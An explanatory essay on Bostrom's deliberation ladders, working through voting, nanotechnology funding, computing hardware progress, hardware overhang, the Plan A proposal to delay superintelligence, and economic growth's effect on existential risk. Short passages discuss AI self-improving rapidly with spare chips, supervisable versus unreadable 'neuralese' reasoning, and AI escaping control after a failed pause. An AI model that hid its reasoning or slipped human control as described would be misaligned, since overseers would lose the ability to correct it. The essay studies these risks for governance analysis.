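# Deliberation ladders: do repeated reversals of a verdict ever settle?

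## What a deliberation ladder is

A deliberation ladder is a sequence of major considerations that point in opposing directions about the same goal or action. Someone who takes them up one at a time keeps switching between deciding for it and deciding against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the pattern in a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. His first example was whether to vote in a national election.

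The obvious answer is that people should vote, because a vote helps put the better candidate in office. But a single vote is extremely unlikely to decide the election, so the voter should spend the time on something else. Then again, the winner's decisions will affect millions of people, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding the result may make voting worthwhile. But if the election is close enough for one vote to decide it, about half the voters are backing the wrong candidate. Either the candidates are about equally good, and the result hardly matters, or voters are terrible judges of candidates, and one more vote adds almost no information. A voter who judges better than most should still vote, but nearly everyone believes they judge better than most.

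Bostrom's slides extend this to ten steps, some of them jokes. One, for example, is that anyone who has got through the first six must be exceptionally savvy and so should vote. He saw no reason to think the ladder ended where he stopped, and he asked how much reason people really have for whatever conclusion they happen to have reached when they stop deliberating.

A rung is one consideration in a ladder, together with the verdict that follows from counting it. A crucial consideration is one that would overturn a person's conclusion if they took it into account. Bostrom gives the example of a hiker who has been fine-tuning a route and working out how much water to pour away, and who then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The sign of an action is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if the reverse is true. A sign flip is a change in the estimated sign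 after a new consideration comes in. Bostrom's ladders consist of crucial considerations, so every rung brings a flip. He also holds the standard of evaluation fixed while the considerations change. A person who first asks what is good for humanity and then what is good for themselves may well get two answers because the question has changed.

A verdict can flip without a new effect being introduced. The EA Forum's *Crucial consideration*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, describes someone who gives up animal products because of factory farming. They then encounter the argument that demand for meat brings more animals into existence, and conclude that eating it is permissible. Later they decide that farm animals' lives contain more suffering than good, and return to a vegan diet. The last two rungs rest on the same fact, that demand for meat increases the number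 of animals, and differ only in the value placed on that increase.

### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom's more serious example is about public funding for nanotechnology, and much of it goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. Here, as in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), nanotechnology means molecular machines called assemblers that could build almost anything from common materials, including copies of themselves.

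The ladder starts with the argument that governments should fund nanotechnology because it could transform medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. The next rung is that governments should not fund it, because the same technology could yield new weapons of mass destruction and so pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Drexler warned that self-copying machines that outcompete bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust within days, and that a state that built assemblers first could quickly turn them into a decisive military force.

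But if the technology is possible, somebody will eventually develop it, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it first. So responsible people should fund it. Drexler argued for this rung at length. He said that researchers who refuse to take part leave the work to others, and that a country that bans the research hands the lead to a more repressive one. He saw nowhere for a worldwide ban to draw the line, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps that each bring some medical, military or economic gain. Inspectors would also have to find laboratories whose dangerous products are microscopic.

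The verdict reverses again when we consider preparation time. If the responsible side is already ahead, extra money only brings the dangerous moment closer and leaves less time to prepare, so governments should not add any. Bostrom's reply, which he credits to Drexler, is the cleverest rung of the ladder and probably the weakest. He argues that almost nobody is preparing for nanotechnology, and that serious preparation will begin only once a massive project to build it is under way. The earlier that project starts, the less advanced the technology it starts from and the longer it will take. Since preparation lasts as long as the project does, starting immediately allows the most preparation. This assumes people will ignore the danger until the project begins and take it seriously from then on. It also conflates starting sooner with spending more, although money that speeds up a project already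 under way shortens the preparation.

The next reversal comes from the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level) or ubiquitous surveillance might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of either. If humanity will have to face all of them anyway, it is better to have nanotechnology later, so one should oppose extra funding for it. Bostrom supports the assumption that humanity will face them all with his "technological completion conjecture", which is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

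His last rung is that scientists will dislike people who oppose their funding and may regard them as enemies of science. A small group that wants influence over safeguards would do better to befriend the researchers than to fight a national budget it cannot change, so it should not oppose funding after all. Drexler had raised the same objection to campaigns to suppress research, which he thought would alienate worried researchers and set potential allies against each other.

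The final verdict, "do not oppose funding", is weaker than "fund", and it concerns what a small group should campaign for. In the same talk, Bostrom's best guess was still that slower progress in nanotechnology would be good for the world. (He guessed the same about computer hardware, and said it was very difficult to tell whether economic growth was good or bad.) His guess about nanotechnology and the verdict on funding can both be right. Drexler never settled on a plain yes or no. He rejected suppression, but also wanted the democracies to keep their lead and delay particular threats until defences were ready. Some of the reversals come from reducing a question with many possible answers to "fund" or "don't fund".

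An earlier dialogue by Bostrom, quoted in the Foresight Institute news item *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech*, ends on a different rung. It closes with the claim that slowing down would increase the risks, and that the best course is to press on at full speed with as much foresight as possible. The speakers are fictional, so the dialogue is poor evidence of what Bostrom believed, but it does show how natural it can seem to stop at that rung.

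Bostrom noted that the same template fits other technologies with large upsides and downsides. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading. The group accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence but argues that they can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. Inevitability was a reason to go ahead in the nanotechnology ladder, but here it is combined with the point about preparation time to argue for delay.

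The template also recurs in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In its simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises their life expectancy if the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below about 97%. Once the model allows the risk to fall as safety research advances, waiting can be better than launching at once, though typically for no more than a few years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In 2014 Bostrom had guessed that AI should arrive somewhat later than it was likely to by default. That guess was about existential risk, whereas the 2026 model counts only the interests of existing people, so the change is not simply a further flip. His preface to the online version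 adds that an all-things-considered verdict on the best timeline would have to include other important factors that the paper leaves out.

Bostrom suggests that such ladders arise partly because the goal reaches so far. Billions of people have tested what makes an ordinary life go well, but someone who wants the best outcome for the whole future cares mostly about things nobody has experienced. He adds that the goal is hard to understand, that humanity may be near a turning point whose outlines are only starting to show, and that thinkers have recently found tools that keep revealing new considerations.

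### Net value and probability

A rung can change the estimated net value of the action or the probability that the action is good. People easily confuse the two. Probability here means how confident a person is, from 0 to 100%.

Suppose a foundation thinks that a project has a 60% chance of saving 100 lives and a 40% chance of causing 200 deaths. The expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 lives. The foundation should turn the project down even though it will probably do good. Now the foundation learns that the bad outcome would cause 100 deaths instead of 200. The expected value becomes 60 − 40 = +20 lives. The sign of the estimate has flipped, but the probability of a good outcome is still 60%.

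A coherent reasoner, often called a Bayesian, revises beliefs by the rules of probability. On a ladder, as elsewhere, such a reasoner's present confidence must equal the confidence they expect, on average, to have later. Say the foundation has ordered a safety review. A favourable review would raise its confidence in the project from 60% to 80%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 30%. It must then think a favourable review 60% likely, since 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. If it thought a favourable review 90% likely, its expected later confidence would be 75%, and it ought to be 75% confident already. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. Dorst infers in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that beliefs which drift in a predictable direction break this rule.

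A climber who has met six reversals can coherently expect a seventh. If the estimated net value is +1, with an 80% chance of dropping to −1 at the next rung and a 20% chance of rising to +9, the average is still +1, even though a flip is likely. But someone who expects to be talked out of a conclusion cannot coherently be very sure of it now, which partly answers Bostrom's question. For example, someone who sees an even chance that the next rung will lower their probability to 50% or less cannot coherently be more than 75% sure now, because even complete certainty in the other half of cases gives an average of at most 75%.

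Estimates of value have no such limit. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a number that swings repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99. A coherent reasoner will very rarely produce such a record if the number is a probability, but the record can be ordinary if the number is the expected value of something that could turn out anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. So repeated large swings in an estimate of net value do not by themselves show bad reasoning.

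### Three things that can settle

Whether a ladder "converges" depends on what is supposed to settle. It could be the running total (the sum of the estimated effects of all the considerations found so far), the verdict (which settles when the running total stops changing sign), or the reasoner's probability that the action is good.

If considerations alternate for and against an action, with effects of 1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 and so on without end, the running total goes 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78, 0.62 and approaches about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Every second consideration counts against the action, but the total never falls below zero, because each subtraction is smaller than the addition just before it. A person could keep hearing objections forever without having reason to change the verdict. Opposing considerations are therefore not enough to produce the reversals in Bostrom's examples.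 To flip the verdict, a consideration must point against the running total and have a step size (the distance it moves the total, in either direction) larger than the total's current distance from zero.

The total and the verdict can settle separately, as four made-up sequences show.

| Effects of successive considerations | Running total | Does the total settle? | Does the verdict settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
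| 1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4, … | 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, … | Yes, at about 0.69 | Yes |
| 2, −1, +1, −1, … | 2, 1, 2, 1, … | No | Yes |
| 1, −3/2, +3/4, −3/8, … | 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, … | Yes, at zero | No |
| 1, −2, +2, −2, … | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | No | No |

In the sequence that settles at zero, the verdict still flips forever, but the stakes keep shrinking, so a person who stopped after a dozen rungs would lose almost nothing. In the last sequence, the stakes are as high at the hundredth flip as at the first.

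Adding up effects is a simplification. "Someone will build it anyway" removes much of the danger from the total rather than adding a benefit, because that danger would come whatever the funder did. The loose compass leaves the hiker with no usable estimate at all. A running total also covers only the effects people have found so far, while a careful expected value includes some allowance for those they have missed.

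The reasoner's probability is the best behaved of the three because it eventually settles, as does any martingale confined to a fixed range, in this case 0 to 100%. *Divisible Updating*, an economics paper on rules for revising beliefs, lists this among the useful properties of Bayesian updating. The probability can settle short of certainty, for example at 55%, if the later considerations carry no more information about the answer. The paper also lists consistency, which means settling on the truth, but only for reasoners whose model of the situation is correctly specified. There is no such guarantee if the model leaves out the possibility that turns out to be true.

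## Should we want faster progress in computing hardware?

Progress in computing hardware means that the same money buys more computation each year. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom guessed that the world would be better off if this progress were slower, mainly because of its effect on artificial intelligence. His book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, explains his reasoning in more detail. Katja Grace laid it out step by step in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), her notes for an online reading group on the book.

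The ladder starts with the view that more computation is plainly good, because making it cheaper improves most things that run on a computer. Bostrom added that cheaper computation made possible the internet, which brought together the people whose ideas went into his book. But he thought existing hardware was probably already good enough to help people communicate and deliberate. Grace reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that people could have said this at almost any time. In the 1800s people probably thought they had enough machines, and in the 1960s they probably thought they had plenty of computing power.

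That is a fair warning against declaring progress finished. But Bostrom judges by existential risk, so an economic benefit counts for him only if it makes humanity safer. The benefit may also arrive slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents the argument of the economist Charles Jones, who accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects it to add only modestly to total economic growth in the medium term.

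### Less time to prepare

Bostrom's main objection is that faster computers make AI easier to build, so it would probably arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. The objection holds only if a shortage of computing power helps hold AI back.

The evidence for that is better now than it was in 2014. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure an AI's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long the tasks it can complete take people. Both the time horizon and the computing power behind AI grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on computation also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, so the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast.

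The best reply is that a year of preparation may be worth much more at one point than at another. Bostrom himself makes this assumption in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself. He assumes that safety research would then progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, before reaching diminishing returns. When the decision-maker in his model can choose both the speed of development and the length of a final pause, it is often best to hurry towards AGI and then wait before deploying it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

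If he is right, faster hardware could be good even though it shortens the total time available, but only if somebody is able to stop at the end. In 2014 Bostrom wanted the leading project to be years ahead of its rivals so that it could slow down without being overtaken, and cheap computing power may make such a lead harder to keep.

### Can computing power replace understanding?

Bostrom's other reason was that people with a ridiculously large amount of computing power might build AI without really knowing what they were doing. Building it with scarce hardware takes more insight, and he thought it better for people with more insight to build AI. Grace pictures this trade-off as a set of curves. Each curve joins the combinations of hardware and software that play the board game Go equally well, so a worse algorithm can match a better one if it has more hardware.

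This argument assumes that computing power can replace ideas, and that the ideas it replaces would have made AI safer.

On the first, Whitfill and colleagues suggest that computing power produces ideas more than it replaces them, since researchers need chips to test their algorithms. But computing power and the time horizon rose together throughout the period, so the historical trend alone cannot separate the effect of chips from that of better algorithms. The experimental evidence they add is limited, as they acknowledge. Their model also rules out, by assumption, a runaway improvement in software without more chips.

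Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated how fast AI would progress once it can do AI research by itself, with the amount of computing power held constant. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the room for improvement in software at about 13 orders of magnitude, meaning that better software could eventually do as much as a ten-trillion-fold increase in chips. Nobody has observed this stage from start to finish, and the estimates depend heavily on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

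Using each unit of computing power better also brings gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026), the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before, so counting only chips would miss a large part of the growth.

This suggests that chips and ideas often advance together, which strengthens the worry about AI arriving sooner and weakens the worry about AI arriving without ideas. It doesn't settle how far chips can replace ideas.

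The second assumption may even be backwards. In a critique of one plan for slowing AI, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* concedes that it is probably safer to make AI more capable with more chips than with cleverer software. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in text people can read, while those with few chips have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", which people can't read. So brute force may be easier to supervise. This argument and Bostrom's could both be right, since he was worried about how much the builders know, not how much of the AI's reasoning they can read. But his brute-force argument is much less secure than his argument about time.

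### Hardware overhang

Hardware overhang is existing computing power that AI could suddenly use once software improves or permission is granted. Suppose researchers find the missing algorithm for human-level AI when the world has far more chips than the algorithm needs. They could immediately run many copies of the AI, or run it very fast, and set it to work on improving AI. This could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

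Bostrom thought that more hardware would make this explosion faster, leave people less opportunity to respond, and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. The one effect in favor of more hardware was that a fast takeoff makes a singleton (a world with a single dominant decision-maker) more likely, which he thought had advantages over a world of competing powers.

This worry is partly an alternative to the worry about time. If chips limit AI, it arrives about as soon as the chips allow, and there are few to spare. If ideas limit it, extra chips pile up but do not bring AI much closer. Both worries count against faster hardware, so Bostrom's verdict holds either way, but adding them together at full strength would be double counting.

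People have drawn three different policies from the idea of an overhang, a reserve of unused computing power that a later AI breakthrough could draw on. Suppose the world's chips can do 100 units of computation and the leading AI projects use 10. The first policy is to slow progress in chips, which limits growth in the 100. The second is to speed up AI development, which raises the 10 so that no large reserve is left. The third is to oppose a pause in AI development, because the 100 would keep growing while the 10 stayed the same. Someone could consistently want slower chip progress and oppose a pause.

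Prominent supporters of the argument for hurrying have included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that takes up much of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand smarter AIs running far faster than people. They point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient.

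They also note that if training an AI takes more chips than running it, the extra chips become available when training ends. According to a reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips, and a copy probably runs on about eight. On those figures, the training chips could run more than 1,000 copies. Hurrying cannot remove this kind of overhang, because every large training run creates one.

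Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman later built far more computing hardware. That matters more for judging his sincerity than for judging the argument. Their point about thresholds is stronger, though it is a conjecture about AI that they support mainly with evidence from evolution and industrial history.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, is about the case against pausing. It says that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit disappears suddenly or somebody evades it, and developers can then catch up with where they would otherwise have been. If developers catch up at once after a three-year pause, the world gets three years of progress in a rush, but if they resume at the old speed, they stay three years behind.

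Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doubts that anyone could catch up completely. A very large training run goes better when the developer has recently learned from one a tenth the size. AI products also bring in revenue, data and talented staff, and a developer who stops making progress gets less of all three. He adds that the overhang objection does not apply to policies that make computation more expensive. For the hardware ladder, this means that slowing chip progress avoids the main technical objection to pausing AI.

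In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical examples of overhang. He went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and another set of 21 case studies. The pattern he wanted to find was steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then a rapid return to the old trend because some important input had kept improving during the pause.

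Heninger found no good example of a technology that paused and then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Progress was extremely rapid for two years, but the record never quite reached its old trend before stalling again. Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern better, but their pause had a technical cause, because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next design would work. Heninger also considered the American prohibition of alcohol. He could not find usable figures for production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

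He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also drives investors and skilled workers elsewhere, and they may not come back quickly. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too. AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips, whereas racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

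Heninger's search is moderately good evidence that an ordinary pause would not end in a sudden leap. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when chips keep accumulating and the restraint ends suddenly, because he found hardly any cases like that. It is mostly evidence about how often those conditions occur.

### The dispute over Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, would create those conditions deliberately. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend the plan in *AI 2040* but do not forecast that it will happen. In their scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the United States and China agree to hold back dangerous software improvements while the world's stock of chips keeps growing.

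80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a plan that prohibits rapid intelligence explosions but lets progress continue at closer to its historical pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the planners rejected a complete shutdown because they expected such an agreement to be unstable. People need to see some progress, and some share of the proceeds, to keep supporting a deal. The advantage of models whose reasoning people can read is another reason for letting computing hardware grow.

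In Forethought's July 2026 critique, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold rise speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. A 100-fold rise is two tenfold rises, so if the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would go 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

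Ten times the computing power gives about five times the speed, so speed rises with computing power to the power of 0.7. This rule sets no minimum on how long an explosion takes, which seems wrong. Someone replying to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objects that some steps have to happen one after another, and that a week-long experiment takes a week however many chips there are.

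Even a small amount of unavoidable waiting makes the explosion take much longer. Suppose it accounts for 5% of the year, or 18 days, and everything else speeds up as Davidson says. The explosion then takes 32 days in 2033 instead of two weeks, and 19 days in 2040 instead of less than a day. The second 100-fold rise in computing power would save only about 13 days. The figure of 600 is therefore very sensitive to how much waiting is unavoidable, though a month would still leave governments very little time.

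Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep working. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's chips.

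Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation and respond within days, but he is more worried that they would choose not to respond. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it fears retaliation, whereas this deal requires a country to attack even though retaliation would probably destroy its own data centres. The plan also requires destroying chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then would make up most of the economy, because a violator could otherwise rebuild.

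He leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments ban new chips and let software improve slowly, mainly because he thinks it is easier to reverse. A government that has held back chips can build more later, but one that has let them accumulate will be very reluctant to destroy them. He admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and he is not sure which arrangement is safer. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought his alternative was meaningfully worse, because progress in software is less predictable and governments would have to agree on which research was dangerous. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan points out that dramatic new designs that need very little computing power have been rare. If that continues, controlling chips controls most of the danger.

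How much the extra chips matter also depends on how dangerous things are without them. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster cannot make matters much worse. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion driven by software, the extra chips could create most of the danger. So Plan A's growing stock of chips should most worry people who were fairly optimistic to begin with.

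### More and smaller projects

Bostrom also thought that cheap hardware would give small projects a better chance of building powerful AI, and that small projects would be less likely to care about safety. The number of capable developers seems likely to rise. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. Better algorithms contribute too. An older report from CNAS, an American think tank, estimates that algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years.

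But the same report predicts that rising costs will leave only a few companies at the frontier. When chips get cheaper, the leaders can buy more of them too, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. So cheaper chips may do little to help small projects reach the frontier first, but they do much more to shorten the time before many projects can copy what the leaders did. That matters most if the leaders want to pause after reaching a dangerous ability, which is often the best choice in Bostrom's 2026 model.

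It is also unclear whether more evenly matched projects would be worse. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project has dozens of companies catch up with the frontier because it fears that one project with an overwhelming lead could seize power. Bostrom's argument holds only if small projects are more reckless than large ones and this recklessness outweighs the danger of concentrated power. He gave reasons to expect the recklessness, but how to weigh the two dangers is largely a matter of judgement.

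### Dangers that AI might remove

Apart from the ordinary benefits, nearly every consideration so far has counted against faster hardware. The verdict could reverse if humanity faces other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence would remove. In the 2014 talk, Bostrom said that someone who expected nanotechnology to cause extinction soon might want to try "the AI wildcard" as soon as possible. He did not expect this himself, and he kept his verdict.

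The verdict depends on two kinds of risk. Some risks build up for as long as humanity waits, and others come all at once when it makes the transition to superintelligence. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions a model by Binder (2021) in which the best time to make the transition is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. Say the chance of a safe transition is now 80%, and another year's work would raise it to 81%, a proportional improvement of 1.25%. Waiting is clearly better if all other existential risks add up to 0.2% a year, but going ahead is better if they add up to 2%.

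Kenzi Amodei argued that the background risk may be higher than Bostrom thought, because of the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation that spread through space. So at least one step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If humanity has already passed that step, it poses no risk to us. But one way of reasoning from the fact that we exist implies that the step is much more likely to be ahead of us.

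She added that AI is a poor candidate for that step, because a superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been. The danger is therefore more likely to come before AI. That would make AI less worrying than it seems and other risks more worrying, including risks nobody has thought of yet.

Each step here is open to doubt. Readers of Grace's notes objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without going on to colonise anything, and that the known risks do not look deadly enough to stop almost everyone, which suggests that the hard step is behind us. Also, some civilisations presumably developed computers faster than others, so if a danger that comes before AI stopped nearly all of them, hurrying did not save many. The argument gives some reason to raise the estimate of background risk, but much less reason to think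 that faster chips would help.

The case for speed is stronger if we count only the interests of people alive now, since superintelligence might let them live far longer. Bostrom's 2026 model does this, using much the same comparison as above but adding ordinary death to the background risk. With 40 years of life left on average, that risk is about 2.5% a year. A year's delay that improves the chance of a safe transition by 1.25% is no longer worth it, even if other existential risks are negligible.

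This conclusion depends on people having no other way to live much longer. Grace noted in 2015 that if existing people have even a modest chance of very long lives by some other means, they have more to lose and should be more careful. Bostrom agrees, saying it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%.

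In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who at 58 is one of the people whose interests the paper counts, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse its viewpoint all things considered, but that it might deserve a voice in a "moral parliament". The paper lists an overhang of chips and algorithms among the ways a pause could go wrong. In the worst case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody can control it.

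### Which reversals are real

If we judge faster hardware progress only by its effect on existential risk, the verdict changes at most twice. It changes from good to bad when we count the earlier arrival of AI, and it could change back if other existential risks are high enough. Hardware overhang and the spread of small projects mostly strengthen the case against faster progress. Counting only people alive now also reverses the verdict, which is important, but that reversal comes from a different standard rather than a new fact about chips.

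Several other apparent reversals come from the word "hardware", which can refer to quite different things:

| What changes | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| The price of computation | How soon powerful AI arrives, and how many projects can afford to build it |
| The total stock of chips | How fast AI could improve after a breakthrough or a broken agreement |
| Who owns the chips | Whether the leading developer can afford to pause |
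| The share of chips used for AI research | How soon powerful AI arrives, with the stock left as it was |

Policies can change one of these without changing the others. Export controls, for example, mainly change who owns the chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose changing only how companies use their chips. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027, and moving the rest to customers and safety research, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

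But the chips would still be there, so a company that abandoned the cap could quickly go from 15% back to 64%, a little over four times as much computing power for research. By the AI Futures Project's fivefold rule, that would make its progress nearly three times as fast. An overhang of chips that nobody has bought yet would take longer to use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing enormous costs are likely to expand in stages, not in one thousandfold jump. So someone worried about a sudden leap should care more about installed chips than about low prices.

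Whether faster hardware progress is good or bad depends partly on how much sooner it brings AI. Whitfill and colleagues suggest it brings AI much sooner, at least until AI can do its own research. It also depends on how much extra chips speed up what happens afterwards, how much unavoidable waiting limits that speedup, and whether the leading developers would really use a lead to pause.

The most important comparison is between the safety gained from a year's delay and the risk that builds up during that year. If the chance of a safe transition is 80% and other existential risks come to 0.2% a year, the delay only has to raise that chance to about 80.2% to be worthwhile. The required increase is small, which makes Bostrom's 2014 guess look reasonable by his own standard. If we use the death rate of people alive now instead of existential risk, the delay would have to raise the chance to about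 82%.

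## Does faster economic growth raise or lower existential risk?

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom imagined an administrator in Oxford's computer science department setting up a mailing list so that colleagues no longer have to enter every address by hand. The list costs almost nothing and helps everybody get a little more done. Yet Bostrom thought it might well make the world worse on average because, apart from a tiny contribution to economic growth, its main effect might be to bring AI closer. He could not tell whether growth itself was good or bad, and people around him who had thought hard about it disagreed with each other.

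Growth is harder to judge than computing hardware because it speeds up safeguards as well as dangers. A richer world may build AI sooner, but it can also pay for more safety research and better vaccines.

### The growth ladder

The ladder starts with the ordinary benefits of growth. Matt Clancy estimates in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) that one year of scientific research raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year and adds about 0.19 years to life expectancy. Growth may also make the world more stable, since people whose incomes are rising have less reason to fight over who gets what.

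The verdict reverses if growth brings dangerous technology before anyone is ready for it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected that Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance of building friendly AI. He argued that many people and machines can share the work of building unsafe AI, while making AI safe depends more on long chains of thought in which each step needs the one before. The extra researchers and computers that growth brings would therefore speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI.

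Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *On Progress and Prosperity* (2014) that general progress changes when things happen much more than it changes what happens. If everything speeds up together, weapons arrive sooner, but so do the defences against them. This argument moves the estimated effect of growth on risk towards zero without reversing its sign. It also suggests looking for things that do not speed up. If there is some chance of nuclear war every year, faster growth means fewer years of exposure before the world reaches safety. But Yudkowsky's long chains of thought also take years, and with faster growth people would complete fewer of them before the danger arrives.

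In 2020 the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a new argument for growth, that richer people buy more safety. Once they have most of what they want, a little more consumption does less for them than a better chance of staying alive. He suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but get humanity through this period sooner. But he also found that if a larger economy creates danger quickly enough and research soon runs into diminishing returns, catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

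In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord argues that whether it is good to bring progress forward depends partly on whether doing so also brings forward humanity's end. Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left, each better than the last, and all progress is moved forward by a year. If the end date stays the same, humanity loses a year at today's standard of living and gains one at the highest standard it will ever reach. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses the year at today's standard and gains nothing. Ord thinks we know too little about which would happen to be confident that advancing progress is good. His argument is about the total value of the future, so it can count against growth even if growth doesn't change the chance of catastrophe.

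### State risk and transition risk

The case for faster hardware also depended on weighing state risks against step risks, a distinction that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain in some condition. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes all at once when they pass a threshold.

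Suppose the world faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year for 100 years, until it develops technology that ends the danger. The chance of surviving all 100 years is 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so the total risk is 9.5%. If progress goes twice as fast, the danger lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%.

Now suppose that introducing the technology that ends the danger carries its own 10% chance of catastrophe. At the original speed, the overall chance of survival is 90.5% × 90% = 81.4%. At double speed, it is 95.1% × 90% = 85.6%. But if moving faster raises the risk of introducing the technology from 10% to about 14.4%, the overall chance of survival falls back to 81.4%.

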